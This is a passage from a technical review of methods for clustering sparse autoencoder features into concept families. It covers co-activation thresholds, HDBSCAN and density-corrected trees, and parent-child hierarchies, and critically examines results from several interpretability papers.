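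The procedure returned roughly 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 features. The researchers inspected about 2,000 of them and again found circles for days and months. The circle for days also had a "weekend" region between Saturday and Sunday, and the circle for months had regions for the seasons, with "winter" between December and January. They found no other clusters that were both obviously interesting and clearly impossible to break into simpler parts.

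They then varied the threshold and the number of neighbours, and checked how closely any resulting cluster matched the original weekday cluster. The number of neighbours hardly mattered, but the threshold did. At low thresholds, all the features merged and the weekday cluster disappeared. At middle thresholds, the cluster was identifiable, and at high thresholds, every feature stood alone. The middle range looked reasonably wide, so the weekday result does not seem to depend on a precise threshold, although other families may need a different range.

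Engels and colleagues suggested single-linkage clustering as a possible improvement for future work. At a threshold of 0.5, it would produce the same groups apart from the effect of the two-neighbour limit, so the main gain would be seeing the groups at every threshold at once. They also proposed using the larger of the cosine and the Jaccard overlap as the similarity. This could group related features that one measure misses, but it would also let a bridge under either measure join two groups.

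### Testing the circles by changing the model's answers

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles. They gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", with 49 combinations for weekdays and 144 for months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, so its circles, although clear, could not be tested this way.

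In the main experiment, the researchers fitted a circle to the model's activations on these prompts. They then moved the activation for one day, such as "Monday", to another day's position on the circle, replaced everything outside the circle with its average, and measured how far the answer shifted. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing all of the layer's activations with those from a prompt about the other day.

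That circle came from the prompts, but a second experiment used the plane that the Mistral weekday cluster had produced at layer 8. The score was the original answer's lead over the new one, so a lower score means a stronger effect. The cluster's plane scored −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the prompts. When the researchers applied both layer-8 circles to layer 6, the cluster's circle scored −2.32, while the fitted one had almost no effect, at 0.03.

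This is strong evidence for the weekday family, because the clustering did not use the model's answers. It is weaker evidence about the other 2,700 or so clusters, because the researchers chose weekdays after inspecting the results and compared the plane with fitted circles but not with planes from other clusters.

### Thresholds on co-activation

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024), in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, linked features that fire on the same tokens in SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. They measured co-occurrence with Jaccard overlap so that very frequent features would not dominate. For GPT-2, they ignored activations below 1.5 to reduce noise.

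The researchers searched for a threshold at which the largest component had no more than 200 features, rather than using a fixed one. This avoids a giant component, but it also makes the largest cluster's size partly their choice. Such a search tends to stop just above the threshold at which a giant component would form, where groups are most sensitive to small changes in the threshold.

Because the search sets one threshold for the whole dictionary, a problem with one group of features can also affect every cluster. In Gemma, many features fired together on the marker that opens a text. These links held a large component together, so the search returned a very high threshold. Clarke and colleagues solved this by ignoring such markers, but a large group of features with a less obvious common cause could raise the threshold in the same way.

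They compared GPT-2 SAEs with between 768 and 49,152 features and found that larger dictionaries had smaller clusters and less co-activation. Dictionary size alone explains part of this. A token with 30 active features has 435 co-active pairs regardless of dictionary size. The largest dictionary has about 4,100 times as many possible pairs as the smallest, so the average pair must fire together far less often. The limit of 200 features also varies in relative size, from 26% of the smallest dictionary to 0.4% of the largest.

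Clarke and colleagues also compared each pair's co-activation with the amount expected if the two features fired independently. Pairs well above that level became less common as dictionaries grew, which arithmetic alone can't explain. They suggest that a small SAE has to combine "red" and "circle", while a larger one has room for a single "red circle" feature. If so, some co-activation clusters reflect the size of the SAE rather than how the language model organises concepts.

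### Clusters of combined and competing meanings

Some of Clarke and colleagues' clusters contain features that combine to express a finer meaning. One Gemma cluster fires on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. It has a central feature that is always active, plus others for phrases such as "some of" and "all of". When the "some of" and "all of" features fire together, the phrase in the text tends to mean something in between. It is closer to "many of" if the "some of" feature is stronger, and closer to "almost all of" if the "all of" feature is stronger.

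A GPT-2 cluster for the days of the week has one feature for each day and an eighth that connects them. The eighth looks like another Tuesday feature when read by itself, but comparing it with the rest of the cluster shows that it fires alongside any of the seven when the day's name has no space before it.

The weekday cluster also shows that chaining can be useful. The seven day features fire on different tokens, so they barely overlap, and complete linkage would never group them together. Only the eighth feature connects them, so if a retrained SAE lacked it, they would be seven isolated features.

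A threshold on Jaccard overlap limits how many features one hub can connect if no two of those features fire on the same token. If a hub links to $m$ such features, at least one of them shares at most $1/m$ of the hub's tokens, so its Jaccard overlap with the hub is at most $1/m$. A threshold above $1/7$ (about 0.143) therefore cuts at least one link from a hub with seven such features, and a threshold above $1/12$ (about 0.083) does the same to a hub with twelve. A method with one threshold for the whole dictionary will lose large families of this kind before small ones.

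Some clusters lack expected members. The GPT-2 cluster for months has no feature for May, even though the SAE contains one. A Gemma cluster for number words covers "two" to "ten" but not "one". Clarke and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds a direction in the activations, to detect number words. The SAE feature for "one" was the closest to that direction, but it rarely fired with the other number features. Co-activation did not reveal the relationship, so the omission was not an accident of the threshold. The researchers suspect absorption.

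Other clusters seem to form because a word is ambiguous. Different GPT-2 features respond to "how" in "how difficult this is" and in "How are you?". Clear examples activate mainly one feature, while a phrase such as "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement, activates several. The features in a Gemma cluster similarly distinguish possessives by whether the owner is a named person, a generic person or an object. The features in such a cluster represent competing readings of one word, so "concept family" is a loose description of them.

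The researchers based these interpretations on plots and example texts, without intervening on the model. For Gemma, they searched clusters of five to seven features for interpretable cases, and found Gemma's clusters harder to interpret in general. The examples show that co-activation components can be meaningful, but not how many are.

### Components within a single prompt

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, did test their components by intervention. They also used Gemma 2 2B, but built a separate graph for each prompt, such as a question about China's capital. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt correlated above 0.9, removed features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text, and took the connected components. Removing frequent features before taking the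 components also removes many of the hubs that could join unrelated groups.

A correlation of 0.9 is easy to reach when the sample is one short prompt. If two features each fire on only one token, and it is the same token, their correlation is exactly 1. Many links may therefore mean only that both features fired on the word "China". Such links can group features about China across layers, but they could also include unrelated features that the word happened to activate.

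Deng and colleagues then switched off one component and amplified another. For example, when they replaced the China component with the Nigeria component on a question about China's language, the model answered "English". These replacements succeeded in 96% of cases for facts about countries, 75% for translation and 48% for changes to verbs. The features' published labels would not have led to the same groups, because none of the components from prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain.

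The researchers chose components partly by the effect of switching them off, and for translation and verbs they merged several components into one. The high success rates are good evidence that the chosen features matter, but weaker evidence that the boundaries between connected components are in the right places.

### Three thresholds in a driving model

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* shows unusually clearly how components change with the threshold. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues trained a driving model that plans a route from one front camera, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go straight, left or right. They started with the 384 features of an SAE trained on the model's last planning layer, excluded 125 that fired on fewer than 0.5% of 106,360 driving scenes and one that fired on more than half, and clustered the remaining 258.

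The study linked two features when their phi coefficient was at or above the threshold, and discarded components with fewer than three features. To check the clusters, it took the 50 scenes that activated each cluster most strongly and counted how many had the same route instruction, or "intent".

| Threshold | Cluster sizes | Features in no cluster | Top 50 scenes with the same intent |
|---|---|---|---|
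| 0.20 | 238 | 20 | 100% |
| 0.35 | 64, 36, 34, 27 | 97 | 100% in every cluster |
| 0.40 | 43, 29, 27, 23, 3, 3 | 130 | 96–100% |

The collapse at 0.20 comes from real correlations among the 238 features, perhaps because many of them depend on the same few inputs. If the features fired independently and the scenes were independent, a typical chance value of phi would be about 0.003, and a giant component would form only at about 0.008. Scenes from the same drive resemble each other, which raises these values, but even if the effective sample size were only 1% of the nominal size, a giant component would form by chance only at about 0.08.

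At 0.35, the four clusters correspond to slow straight driving, left turns, fast straight driving and right turns. Raising the threshold to 0.40 keeps 43 of 64 features in the slow straight cluster, 27 of 36 in left turns, 29 of 34 in fast straight and 23 of 27 in right turns. The new clusters had to lie inside the old ones, because raising a threshold can only split clusters or remove features from them. It is more informative that each cluster kept a large core instead of breaking into several sizeable pieces. No threshold between 0.20 and 0.35 was tested, so it is unclear how far below 0.35 the threshold could go before the four clusters merge.

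The 94.3% agreement with modularity clustering, the second method that needs no threshold, also supports the four clusters. The paper gives this figure as a share of the retained features, but no whole number out of the 258 retained features, or out of the 161 in clusters, rounds to 94.3%. However, 362 out of 384 does. If the count included the 126 excluded features, which would agree automatically, the agreement among the retained features would be 236 out of 258, or 91.5%, which is still high.

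The check against route intent doesn't distinguish useful clusters from a collapsed one, because the single component of 238 features also scores 100%. The researchers also assigned every scene to its most active cluster and recovered the intent with 98.3% accuracy. But the accuracies for each class (99.8% for straight, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right) imply that between 78% and 89% of the scenes were straight, so always guessing "straight" would have been right at least 78% of the time.

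More importantly, the model received route intent as an input, and its motion history input included speed. So although the clustering never used the labels, the model had been given the same information. In a separate test, intent and motion history accounted for 67% of the variation in the features without the image. The clusters show that these inputs still organise the features in the last planning layer, but not that the model discovered the categories from the camera images.

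The researchers also changed individual features and measured effects such as braking, but they did not intervene on whole clusters. They analysed one small SAE, trained with one random seed, which had no more features than the activation vector had entries. SAEs for language models often have dozens of times as many features as entries, so they have far more room for the overlapping and intermediate features that could form bridges.

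## Trees corrected for density

A similarity threshold treats links of equal strength alike, whether they pass through a crowded region of features or a nearly empty one. Density-based methods take this difference into account by defining a cluster as a region where items lie close together, separated from other such regions by sparser space. This lets them distinguish two groups connected by a dense band of features from two groups with only a stray feature between them.

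### What single linkage recovers

Suppose the items are a random sample from a population with density $f(x)$. At a density level $\lambda$, the clusters are the connected pieces of the region where $f(x)\ge\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ can only shrink or split these pieces, so the clusters at all levels form a tree. A dendrogram built from the sample estimates that tree.

Stuetzle (2003), in *Estimating the cluster tree of a density*, explains that single linkage gives the exact tree of a very crude density estimate, which depends at each point only on the distance to the nearest item.

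Hartigan (1981), in *Consistency of Single Linkage for High-Density Clusters*, showed that as the sample grows, this tree becomes correct in one dimension but not in two or more. In one dimension, if a sparser area separates two dense regions, single linkage eventually puts all the sampled items from each region in a separate cluster. In two or more dimensions, any single-linkage cluster that contains every sampled item from one region will also contain nearly all the items from the other.

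The reason is that a giant component forms once items average a fixed number of links, while including every item takes an average that grows with the sample size. A threshold loose enough to include a whole dense region therefore also lets a giant component form in the valley, where the density is lower but not zero, and this component connects the two regions before either is complete. On a line, by contrast, a path can't go around a gap, and in a large sample the widest gap falls where the density is lowest.

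Single linkage can still recover part of each region. Hartigan proved that, if the valley between two regions is deep enough, single linkage finds a separate cluster in each one that contains a sizeable fraction of the region's items and passes close to every point in it. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2014) report in *Consistent procedures for cluster tree estimation and pruning* that Penrose later extended this to valleys of any depth. For SAE features, this suggests that single linkage may find the core of a family at a strict threshold, but a threshold loose enough to include the last members may also let in another family.

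None of this is a reason to prefer average or complete linkage. Hartigan considered both "hopelessly inconsistent" for this purpose, because their final clusters depend on the range of the data rather than on where the data are dense.

### Mode analysis and robust single linkage

Wishart's 1969 mode analysis addressed chaining by ignoring items in sparse regions. In its simplest form, the user estimates the density around each item, removes items below a chosen level, and applies single linkage to the rest. A single level may not reveal every cluster, so Wishart also proposed a hierarchical version. He did not prove that either version finds the right tree, so users had no principled way to choose how many neighbours an item needs to count as dense.

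Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2010), in *Rates of convergence for the cluster tree*, gave a proof for a modified version, now called robust single linkage. At each radius $r$, it keeps only items with at least $k$ items within $r$, including the item itself. It then links any two kept items that are at most $\alpha r$ apart and takes the connected components. Setting $k=2$ and $\alpha=1$ gives ordinary single linkage, while Wishart's rule keeps $\alpha=1$ and uses a larger $k$. Setting $\alpha$ above 1 allows links across small random gaps inside a dense region.

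The guarantee concerns two dense regions with a valley between them. With high probability, there is a radius at which all the sampled items in each region are connected to one another and the two regions are still separate. Ordinary single linkage can't promise this in more than one dimension. The 2014 version of the theorem requires $\alpha$ to be between $\sqrt2$ and 2, and $k$ to be at least on the order of

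$$\frac{d\log n}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $n$ is the number of items, and $\epsilon$ is the fraction by which the valley's density falls below that of the two regions. The distance to the $k$th-nearest item in the dense regions must also be small compared with the width of the valley.

Hartigan's criterion only requires different regions to end up in different branches. *Beyond Hartigan Consistency* (Eldridge, Belkin and Wang, 2015) showed that a tree can satisfy it and still break one region into several false branches. The paper also proved that robust single linkage meets a stricter standard, which also requires the levels at which items join to approach the correct ones.

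### HDBSCAN step by step

HDBSCAN is the density-based method that researchers have applied to SAE features. Campello, Moulavi and Sander (2013), in *Density-Based Clustering Based on Hierarchical Density Estimates*, introduced it. It has two main settings, the number of neighbours $k$ and a minimum cluster size $m$, and works as follows:

1. Find each item's core distance, $\text{core}_k(x)$, which is the distance to its $k$th-nearest item. Campello and colleagues count the item itself, so $k=3$ means the second-nearest other item. A large core distance indicates a sparse neighbourhood.
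2. Replace every distance with the mutual reachability distance:
$$d_{\text{mreach}}(x,y)=\max\{\text{core}_k(x),\ \text{core}_k(y),\ d(x,y)\}$$
Distances between items in crowded regions stay the same, while a sparse item moves away from everything to at least its core distance.
3. Build the minimum spanning tree of the new distances, which gives a single-linkage dendrogram.
4. Condense the dendrogram. Starting from the top, a split counts only if at least two of the resulting groups have $m$ or more items. Otherwise, the cluster keeps its identity and merely loses a few items.
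5. Score each remaining cluster by its stability. If a cluster first appears at distance $b$ and item $x$ leaves it at distance $e_x$, the score is
$$S=\sum_x\left(\frac{1}{e_x}-\frac{1}{b}\right)$$
Large clusters that persist over a wide range of densities score highly.
6. Choose the set of clusters with the greatest total stability, without choosing any cluster that lies inside another. The cluster that contains the whole dataset is not eligible.
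7. Label every item outside the chosen clusters as noise.

Unlike a single threshold, step 6 can cut different branches at different levels. This matters if one family of features is much tighter than another.

At the end of his 1981 paper, Hartigan proposed applying single linkage to distances based on each pair's $k$th neighbours, which is close to step 2. However, the strong guarantee does not cover mutual reachability, which corresponds to $\alpha=1$. The known proof for that case needs a $k$ that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions $d$. Chaudhuri and colleagues left open whether a $k$ of about $d\log n$ would be enough.

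### Feature G under HDBSCAN

The effect of the bridging feature G, which joined ABC to DEF at a similarity of 0.55, depends heavily on the density of the two families. Distances below are one minus similarity, and the minimum cluster size is 3. The whole group separates from the rest of the dictionary at a distance of 0.85, roughly as expected if the other features were unrelated directions in GPT-2.

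| Features | $k$ | Groups at a cut of 0.5 | Clusters that HDBSCAN chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to G | 2 | all seven together | all seven together |
| A to G | 3 | BCDEG, with A and F as noise | all seven together |
| Two near-copies each of B and E added | 4 | two families of five, with G as noise | two families of five, with G as noise |
| One near-copy of G also added | 4 | all twelve together | two families of five, with both Gs as noise |

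With $k=2$, the core distance is the distance to the nearest neighbour, so mutual reachability changes nothing. Raising $k$ to 3 makes the result worse. G's two nearest neighbours are both 0.45 away, but A's second-nearest is 0.60 away, so A appears to be in a sparser region than G, the bridge. A and F drop out at the cut, while G stays in the middle of the group.

The correction works once the families are denser. With the extra copies and $k=4$, G's core distance is 0.65, while no family member's is above 0.35. G no longer bridges the families, so they join at 0.55 through the direct link between C and D, as they did before G was added.

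A single near-copy of G undoes this by lowering G's core distance to 0.45, so the two families join at that distance again. HDBSCAN still separates them, because the families persist to much higher densities than the bridge does. Their stabilities add up to about 20, against 12.5 for the combined group.

For the original seven features, however, ABC and DEF have a combined stability of 5.2, less than the whole group's 7.3, so HDBSCAN keeps the chain. It can therefore still merge small, loose families when the bridge between them is almost as dense as they are. If features filled the gap between two families as densely as the families themselves, HDBSCAN would return one cluster, which would be correct under the density definition.

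### Clusters of GPT-2 and Gemma features

*HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters of the SAE Decoder Matrix* (Lim, Tantia and Sinem, 2024) applies HDBSCAN with cosine distance to decoder directions from every layer of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. The settings given for an animation of the clusters across layers are a minimum cluster size of 3, a $k$ of 3 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.3. This $\epsilon$ is presumably the distance below which the software stops splitting clusters.

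Most features ended up as noise. In GPT-2, the best layer had about 35% of its features in clusters, or roughly 8,600 out of 24,576. In Gemma, HDBSCAN labelled more than 90% as noise in every layer. The researchers had hoped the noise would collect unhelpful features, such as those that respond only to the markers at the start or end of a text, but it included far too many other features.

They describe several of the remaining clusters in GPT-2:

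- Compass directions (layer 0): 17 features for words such as "northern", "South" and "western", including one for "northeast".
- Days of the week (layer 5): seven days and the word "Yesterday". A two-dimensional plot of the directions showed a circular pattern like the one Engels and colleagues found.
- The word "side" (layer 5): five features for different uses of the word.
- Cooking (layer 8): 11 features, whose strongest examples together concern recipes and ingredients.

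The compass cluster looks like a convincing compact family, but it is weak evidence about how GPT-2 organises concepts, because the layer 0 SAE reads activations before the first layer processes them. Its features therefore describe the model's stored vectors for individual words. The "side" cluster is a family in the same limited sense as Grandien and colleagues' "pool", since its members share a word more clearly than a meaning.

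The cooking cluster is harder to judge. GPT-4o mini labelled each feature separately, and five of the 11 labels don't mention food. Two refer to punctuation, and the others to spatial relationships, numerical values and adjustments to a setting. Lim and colleagues conclude that the individual labels missed the common theme. That is plausible, because GPT-4o mini could easily label a feature for punctuation in recipes "punctuation". But it would also give these labels if the cluster had picked up unrelated features. Counting how often the five features fire outside recipes would help settle the question.

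The researchers chose these examples by hand. Layer 5 had at least 1,297 clusters, since one is numbered 1296 and the software numbers them from 0, and a few good examples can't show what share are meaningful. Maps of the clusters also looked similar in neighbouring layers, although each layer had its own SAE. This is mildly encouraging, but the researchers compared the maps by eye and did not match individual clusters.

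It is also unclear whether the density correction produced the good clusters. When a reader asked about other methods, the team replied that k-means (which assigns each item to the nearest of a fixed number of centres) and agglomerative clustering had given "mixed results". They gave no figures and did not name the linkage rule used for agglomerative clustering.

A minimum cluster size of 3 is also very permissive. Stuetzle drew 600 points from three round clusters in two dimensions and recorded the size of the smaller group at each split in the single-linkage tree. The smaller group had 194 and 94 points at the two real splits, but it had as many as 29 at splits that arose by chance. HDBSCAN uses stability scores to remove some chance clusters, but it compares each cluster's score only with the scores of clusters above and below it in the tree, so three unrelated features could still form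 a cluster if they happened to be slightly closer to one another than to anything else. Lim and colleagues' clusters would be easier to assess if each were listed with the cosines between its members.

### What the noise label means

The simplest explanation for the high noise rates is that most features have no family. Feature splitting creates groups of similar directions, so when an SAE represents a concept with a single feature, that feature may have no close neighbours. This would also explain the difference between the models. GPT-2's SAEs had 32 features for each dimension of the activation vector, while Gemma's, with about 16,000 features, had seven, which left less room for splitting.

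But Gemma's activation vectors also have three times as many entries as GPT-2's (2,304 versus 768), and density is harder to estimate in more dimensions, so comparing the two models can't distinguish between the explanations. For the last layer of GPT-2, the noise rate passed 90% only under some settings, so the label depends on the settings as well as the features.

The theory suggests how difficult the estimation is. For GPT-2, $d\log n$ is about 7,800, almost a third of the dictionary, and for Gemma it is about 22,000, more than the number of features. Lim and colleagues used a $k$ of 3. Another algorithm might need fewer features. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved a minimum sample size for any method, and in hundreds of dimensions it is far below what their guarantee for robust single linkage requires.

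Differences in density are also harder to detect in high dimensions. The volume of a ball grows with the $d$th power of its radius, so doubling the density shortens the distance to the $k$th neighbour by a factor of only $2^{1/d}$, a reduction of less than 0.1% in 768 dimensions. A group has to be enormously denser than its surroundings before its neighbour distances are noticeably shorter, so HDBSCAN will mainly find features with very similar directions and label looser families as noise.

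These calculations may be too pessimistic if related features occupy only a few dimensions. For clusters of GPT-2 decoder directions, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* reports a median of 2.18 features per dimension needed to capture 80% of a cluster's variance. At that ratio, the 17 compass features would need about eight dimensions. Even then, $d\log n$ would be about 80, several times the size of the family.

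The theory also assumes that the items are independent draws from a population, but decoder directions are not independent, because an SAE learns all its features together. A region may be dense because its concept was common in training or useful to split into many features. An important concept with only two or three loosely related features would lie in a sparse region.

A family may also be visible under a different measure of similarity. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studied SAEs for two models of gene activity in single cells. The decoder directions were nearly at right angles, with a mean cosine of 0.0007, so the researchers mapped the co-activation network instead and found coherent modules in it. The mean cosine alone is weak evidence that the features lack families, since almost all pairs in any large dictionary are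 unrelated. But the modules show that features can have relatives that don't appear in a map of decoder directions.

A noise label shows only that a feature did not belong to a dense enough group under one measure and one set of settings, so the feature may still have a family. In line with this, Lim and colleagues suggested assigning noise features to clusters through their nearest neighbours. They also proposed that anyone steering a model away from a cluster should include features within a set distance of its members. Both ideas could recover missing members, but they also bring back the weak links that the density correction removed.

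*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) assigns every decoder direction to one of 512 or 768 low-dimensional subspaces instead of labeling some as noise, and then keeps only the clusters with an estimated rank of at least 3. This may help it detect looser families, but it also forces features without relatives into clusters.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applied HDBSCAN to SAE features from a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity. It grouped the features by their responses to moving striped patterns and highlighted a cluster of 14 that responded to one direction of movement. Before clustering, the researchers compressed the responses with UMAP, which makes low-dimensional maps by keeping neighbours together. The compression makes density easier to estimate, but UMAP doesn't preserve density, so a noise rate from such a map would not be comparable with Lim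 and colleagues' figures.

*Clustering without clusters* (2026), a study of brain recordings, has a better way to use the noise rate. It runs HDBSCAN with minimum cluster sizes from 0.25% to 12% of the data and tracks both the number of clusters and the share of noise. If the data has several distinct clusters, they should persist over a range of sizes, while a continuum should show one core that shrinks. For a GPT-2 dictionary, even 0.25% would be 61 features, so the scan would have to start much lower to detect a family as small as the 17 compass features.

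## Parent and child features in co-activation trees

Conditional probability can show which feature in a family is the general one, which correcting for density doesn't do. An "algebra" feature should rarely fire without "mathematics", while "mathematics" often fires without "algebra". Several research groups have used this asymmetry to look for families with a general parent and more specific children.

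### Building families from abstracts

O'Neill and colleagues worked with whole documents instead of tokens. They used an OpenAI model to turn the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine-learning papers into one vector each, and trained separate SAEs on the two fields. Two features co-activate here if they fire on the same abstract. The method has eight steps:

1. Discard features that are hard to label. GPT-4o writes a label for each feature, and GPT-4o mini uses it to predict which abstracts activate the feature. The predictions must score at least 0.8 on both correlation and F1, a measure of accuracy that penalises misses and false alarms.
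2. For each pair, divide the number of abstracts on which features $i$ and $j$ both fire by the number on which $i$ fires. This gives $P(j\mid i)$.
3. Set values below 0.1 to zero.
4. Build a maximum spanning tree from the remaining values.
5. Point each link from the more frequent feature to the less frequent one.
6. Start from each root, a feature with no link pointing to it, and follow the arrows. The features reached form a family.
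7. Remove the parents, rebuild the tree and search again, for three rounds in total.
8. If two families share more than 60% of their combined members, treat them as duplicates and keep one.

Following the arrows in step 6 limits chaining. Suppose two frequent features, "galaxy surveys" and "neural networks", both link to a rare feature for classifying galaxies by shape. Connected components would merge everything below the two frequent features into one group. The search in step 6 reaches the rare feature from both frequent features but never goes back up, so the two families share only that feature.

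The search can still chain features downwards. If B fires on half of the abstracts where C fires, and A fires on half of those where B fires, C can end up in A's family even though A and C never fire on the same abstract. Step 5 also makes one feature in every linked pair the parent, whether or not it is more general, so two features for near-synonyms would become parent and child merely because one word is more common.

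### How the families scored

O'Neill and colleagues scored a family by having GPT-4o write one description from the members' labels and predict which abstracts would activate the family. They also calculated a parent–child ratio, which compares how often the parent fires with a child to how often two children fire together. A clean family reaches 0.8 on both F1 and correlation.

| Field | Active features per abstract | Features in the SAE | Family size | F1 | Correlation | Parent–child ratio | Features in clean families |
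|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 16 | 3,072 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 10.99 | 36% |
| Astrophysics | 32 | 6,144 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 11.75 | 31% |
| Astrophysics | 64 | 9,216 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 6.87 | 24% |
| Machine learning | 16 | 3,072 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 2.44 | 23% |
| Machine learning | 32 | 6,144 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 3.50 | 30% |
| Machine learning | 64 | 9,216 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 41% |

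In each of the six SAEs, most features did not belong to a clean family. O'Neill and colleagues describe the low-scoring families as mostly spurious. The SAE with the largest share of features in clean families also had the lowest parent–child ratio, 1.22, which means its children fired with one another almost as often as with their parent. Across individual families, they found only a weak correlation (0.22) between this ratio and interpretability.

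The F1 scores are hard to interpret because O'Neill and colleagues give no scores for random groups of well-labelled features. Step 1 had already removed every feature that was difficult to label, and a description could predict the activations of several unrelated features just by listing their topics. They do show that features co-activate 1.78 to 8.35 times as much within families as between them, but they had used co-activation to form the families.

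The researchers also tried the families in a search engine for papers. They raised or lowered all the features in a family at once, then asked a language model to identify from the new results which topic had changed. Families worked about as well as single features. Lowering a family worked better than having a language model rewrite the query, but raising one did not. This test is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the clustering, though the researchers chose highly interpretable families for it.

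The SAE for machine-learning papers also supports one family from the largest astrophysics SAE, a "machine learning" family of eight features that includes "transformers", "Gaussian processes" and "regression analysis". O'Neill and colleagues matched each feature to the most similar direction in the machine-learning SAE. Using the matched features' labels instead of the originals lowered the prediction scores by only 0.06 to 0.07 on average. So the family's members are recognisable in a second SAE, but the researchers did not test whether the matched features form a family there.

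### Frequent features as false parents

A feature that fires on many abstracts can become a parent without sharing any meaning with its children, because conditional probability favours frequent features. Suppose feature H fires on 20% of abstracts and a rare feature fires on 1%, independently of H. The probability of H given the rare feature is then 0.20, twice the threshold of 0.1, and the probability of the rare feature given H is 0.01.

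O'Neill and colleagues don't specify how they combined the two values for the tree. They applied the threshold before building the tree, which would remove the 0.01 and probably leave the 0.20. Averaging the two values first would give 0.105, which also passes the threshold. Taking the smaller value would exclude H, but it would also prevent any child less than a tenth as frequent as its parent from linking to that parent, even if the child never fired without the parent.

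A maximum spanning tree always includes each feature's strongest link. Two unrelated features that each fire on 1% of abstracts have a link value of only 0.01, so if links to H have a value of 0.20, the tree connects H to every feature that has no stronger link. This produces a star of unrelated features around H.

This error differs from chaining, where each link joins features that really are similar. In a star, all the members are within two links of one another but every link is false, so a short path through the tree doesn't guarantee a real relationship. Step 7 breaks up the whole star by removing H after the first round, but the star remains on the list of families, and the next most frequent feature can form another.

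The SAEs' sparsity limits the number of these hubs. With 16 active features per abstract, at most 160 features can fire on 10% of abstracts or more, and with 64, at most 640 can. The average feature fires on only 0.5% to 0.7% of abstracts. Step 1 should also remove frequent features with no clear meaning, but it would keep a frequent feature that is easy to label, such as one for computer simulations.

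Slightly less frequent features can also become hubs by chance. If a rare feature fires on only 25 abstracts, an unrelated feature that fires on 8% of abstracts has about a 32% chance of passing the threshold.

The parent–child ratio doesn't distinguish these false families from real ones. The table compares H and its unrelated children with a real family, in which the children never fire without the parent and fire independently of one another in the abstracts where the parent fires.

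| | Unrelated hub | Real parent |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts on which the parent fires | 20% | 5% |
| Abstracts on which each child fires | 1% | 1% |
| Abstracts with the parent and a given child | 0.2% | 1% |
| Abstracts with two given children | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Parent–child ratio | 20 | 5 |
| Parent's firing rate when the child fires, divided by its overall rate | 1 | 20 |

The unrelated hub has a ratio of 20, higher than any O'Neill and colleagues reported, while the real parent has a ratio of 5. When features fire independently, the ratio is the parent's frequency divided by the child's. The last row of the table is more useful because it shows whether the parent fires with the child more often than expected from its overall frequency.

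A later workshop paper by the same team, *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure* (Ye, O'Neill and colleagues, 2024), has the same problem. It describes the families as "distinct hierarchical clusters" and, according to Grandien and colleagues, also measures the strength of the hierarchy by comparing parent–child with child–child co-activation.

Absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on inputs that activate a more specific one, makes hubs more harmful. Suppose absorption leaves "mathematics" firing on only 15% of the abstracts that activate "algebra", while H, an unrelated hub, fires on 20% of them by chance. The tree then links "algebra" to H instead of its real parent, "mathematics".

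### Keeping more than one parent

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, looked for parents among image features and did not build a tree. They made $u$ a parent of $v$ if the following score reached a threshold:

$$C_{uv}=\frac{\text{total activation of } v \text{ where } u \text{ is also active}}{\text{total activation of } v}$$

This is the conditional probability of $u$ given $v$, except that places where $v$ fires strongly count for more. The method keeps every link above the threshold, so a feature can have several parents.

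Wittenmayer and colleagues calculated the score over small patches of each image. Over whole images, "field" would often accompany "cow" and could look like its parent. Most patches that show part of a cow don't show much of the field, so using patches should weaken this false link. An abstract is more like a whole image than a patch, so two topics that astronomers often combine in one paper will co-activate even if neither is a special case of the other.

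In a study of about 1,000 features with five raters for each, Wittenmayer and colleagues found that people judged the relationships accurate. These ratings are useful here because the method did not use them to choose the links.

### What a hierarchy should satisfy

Grandien and colleagues used the same score to compare hierarchies from different kinds of SAE. They set out seven requirements and a way to measure each one without human labels:

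| Requirement | What they measured |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another |
| Abstractness | Whether the parent's images are more varied than the child's |
| Sibling similarity | Whether children of the same parent respond to similar images |
| Activation implication | How often the parent is active when the child is |
| Activation dominance | How often the parent is at least as strong as the child when both are active |
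| Frequent refinement | How often an active parent has at least one active child |
| Conditional correlation | Whether the parent tends to be stronger when its strongest child is stronger |

The requirements distinguish problems that a single co-activation score would combine. For example, an always-active feature satisfies activation implication perfectly, but its children are unlikely to resemble one another. To check the measures of abstractness and sibling similarity, Grandien and colleagues applied them to ImageNet, an image collection with a known class hierarchy. The child class scored as more specific than its parent in 94% of links, so the abstractness measure works well when the hierarchy is real.

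For the SAE features, they required a score of at least 0.9. A hub that fired independently of the other features would have to be active on about 90% of the images to reach that score. They also ignored features that fired on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images, removed roots with fewer than five descendants, and deleted direct links between features already connected by a longer path.

Hubs still appeared even with a high threshold. Grandien and colleagues removed any feature whose children made up at least 5% of the dictionary, or about 307 children, because such features had no clear meaning and many were always active. For the standard TopK SAE, leaving them in made the graph larger but its features less coherent. This filter would still miss a false parent with 200 children.

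### Mostly two levels

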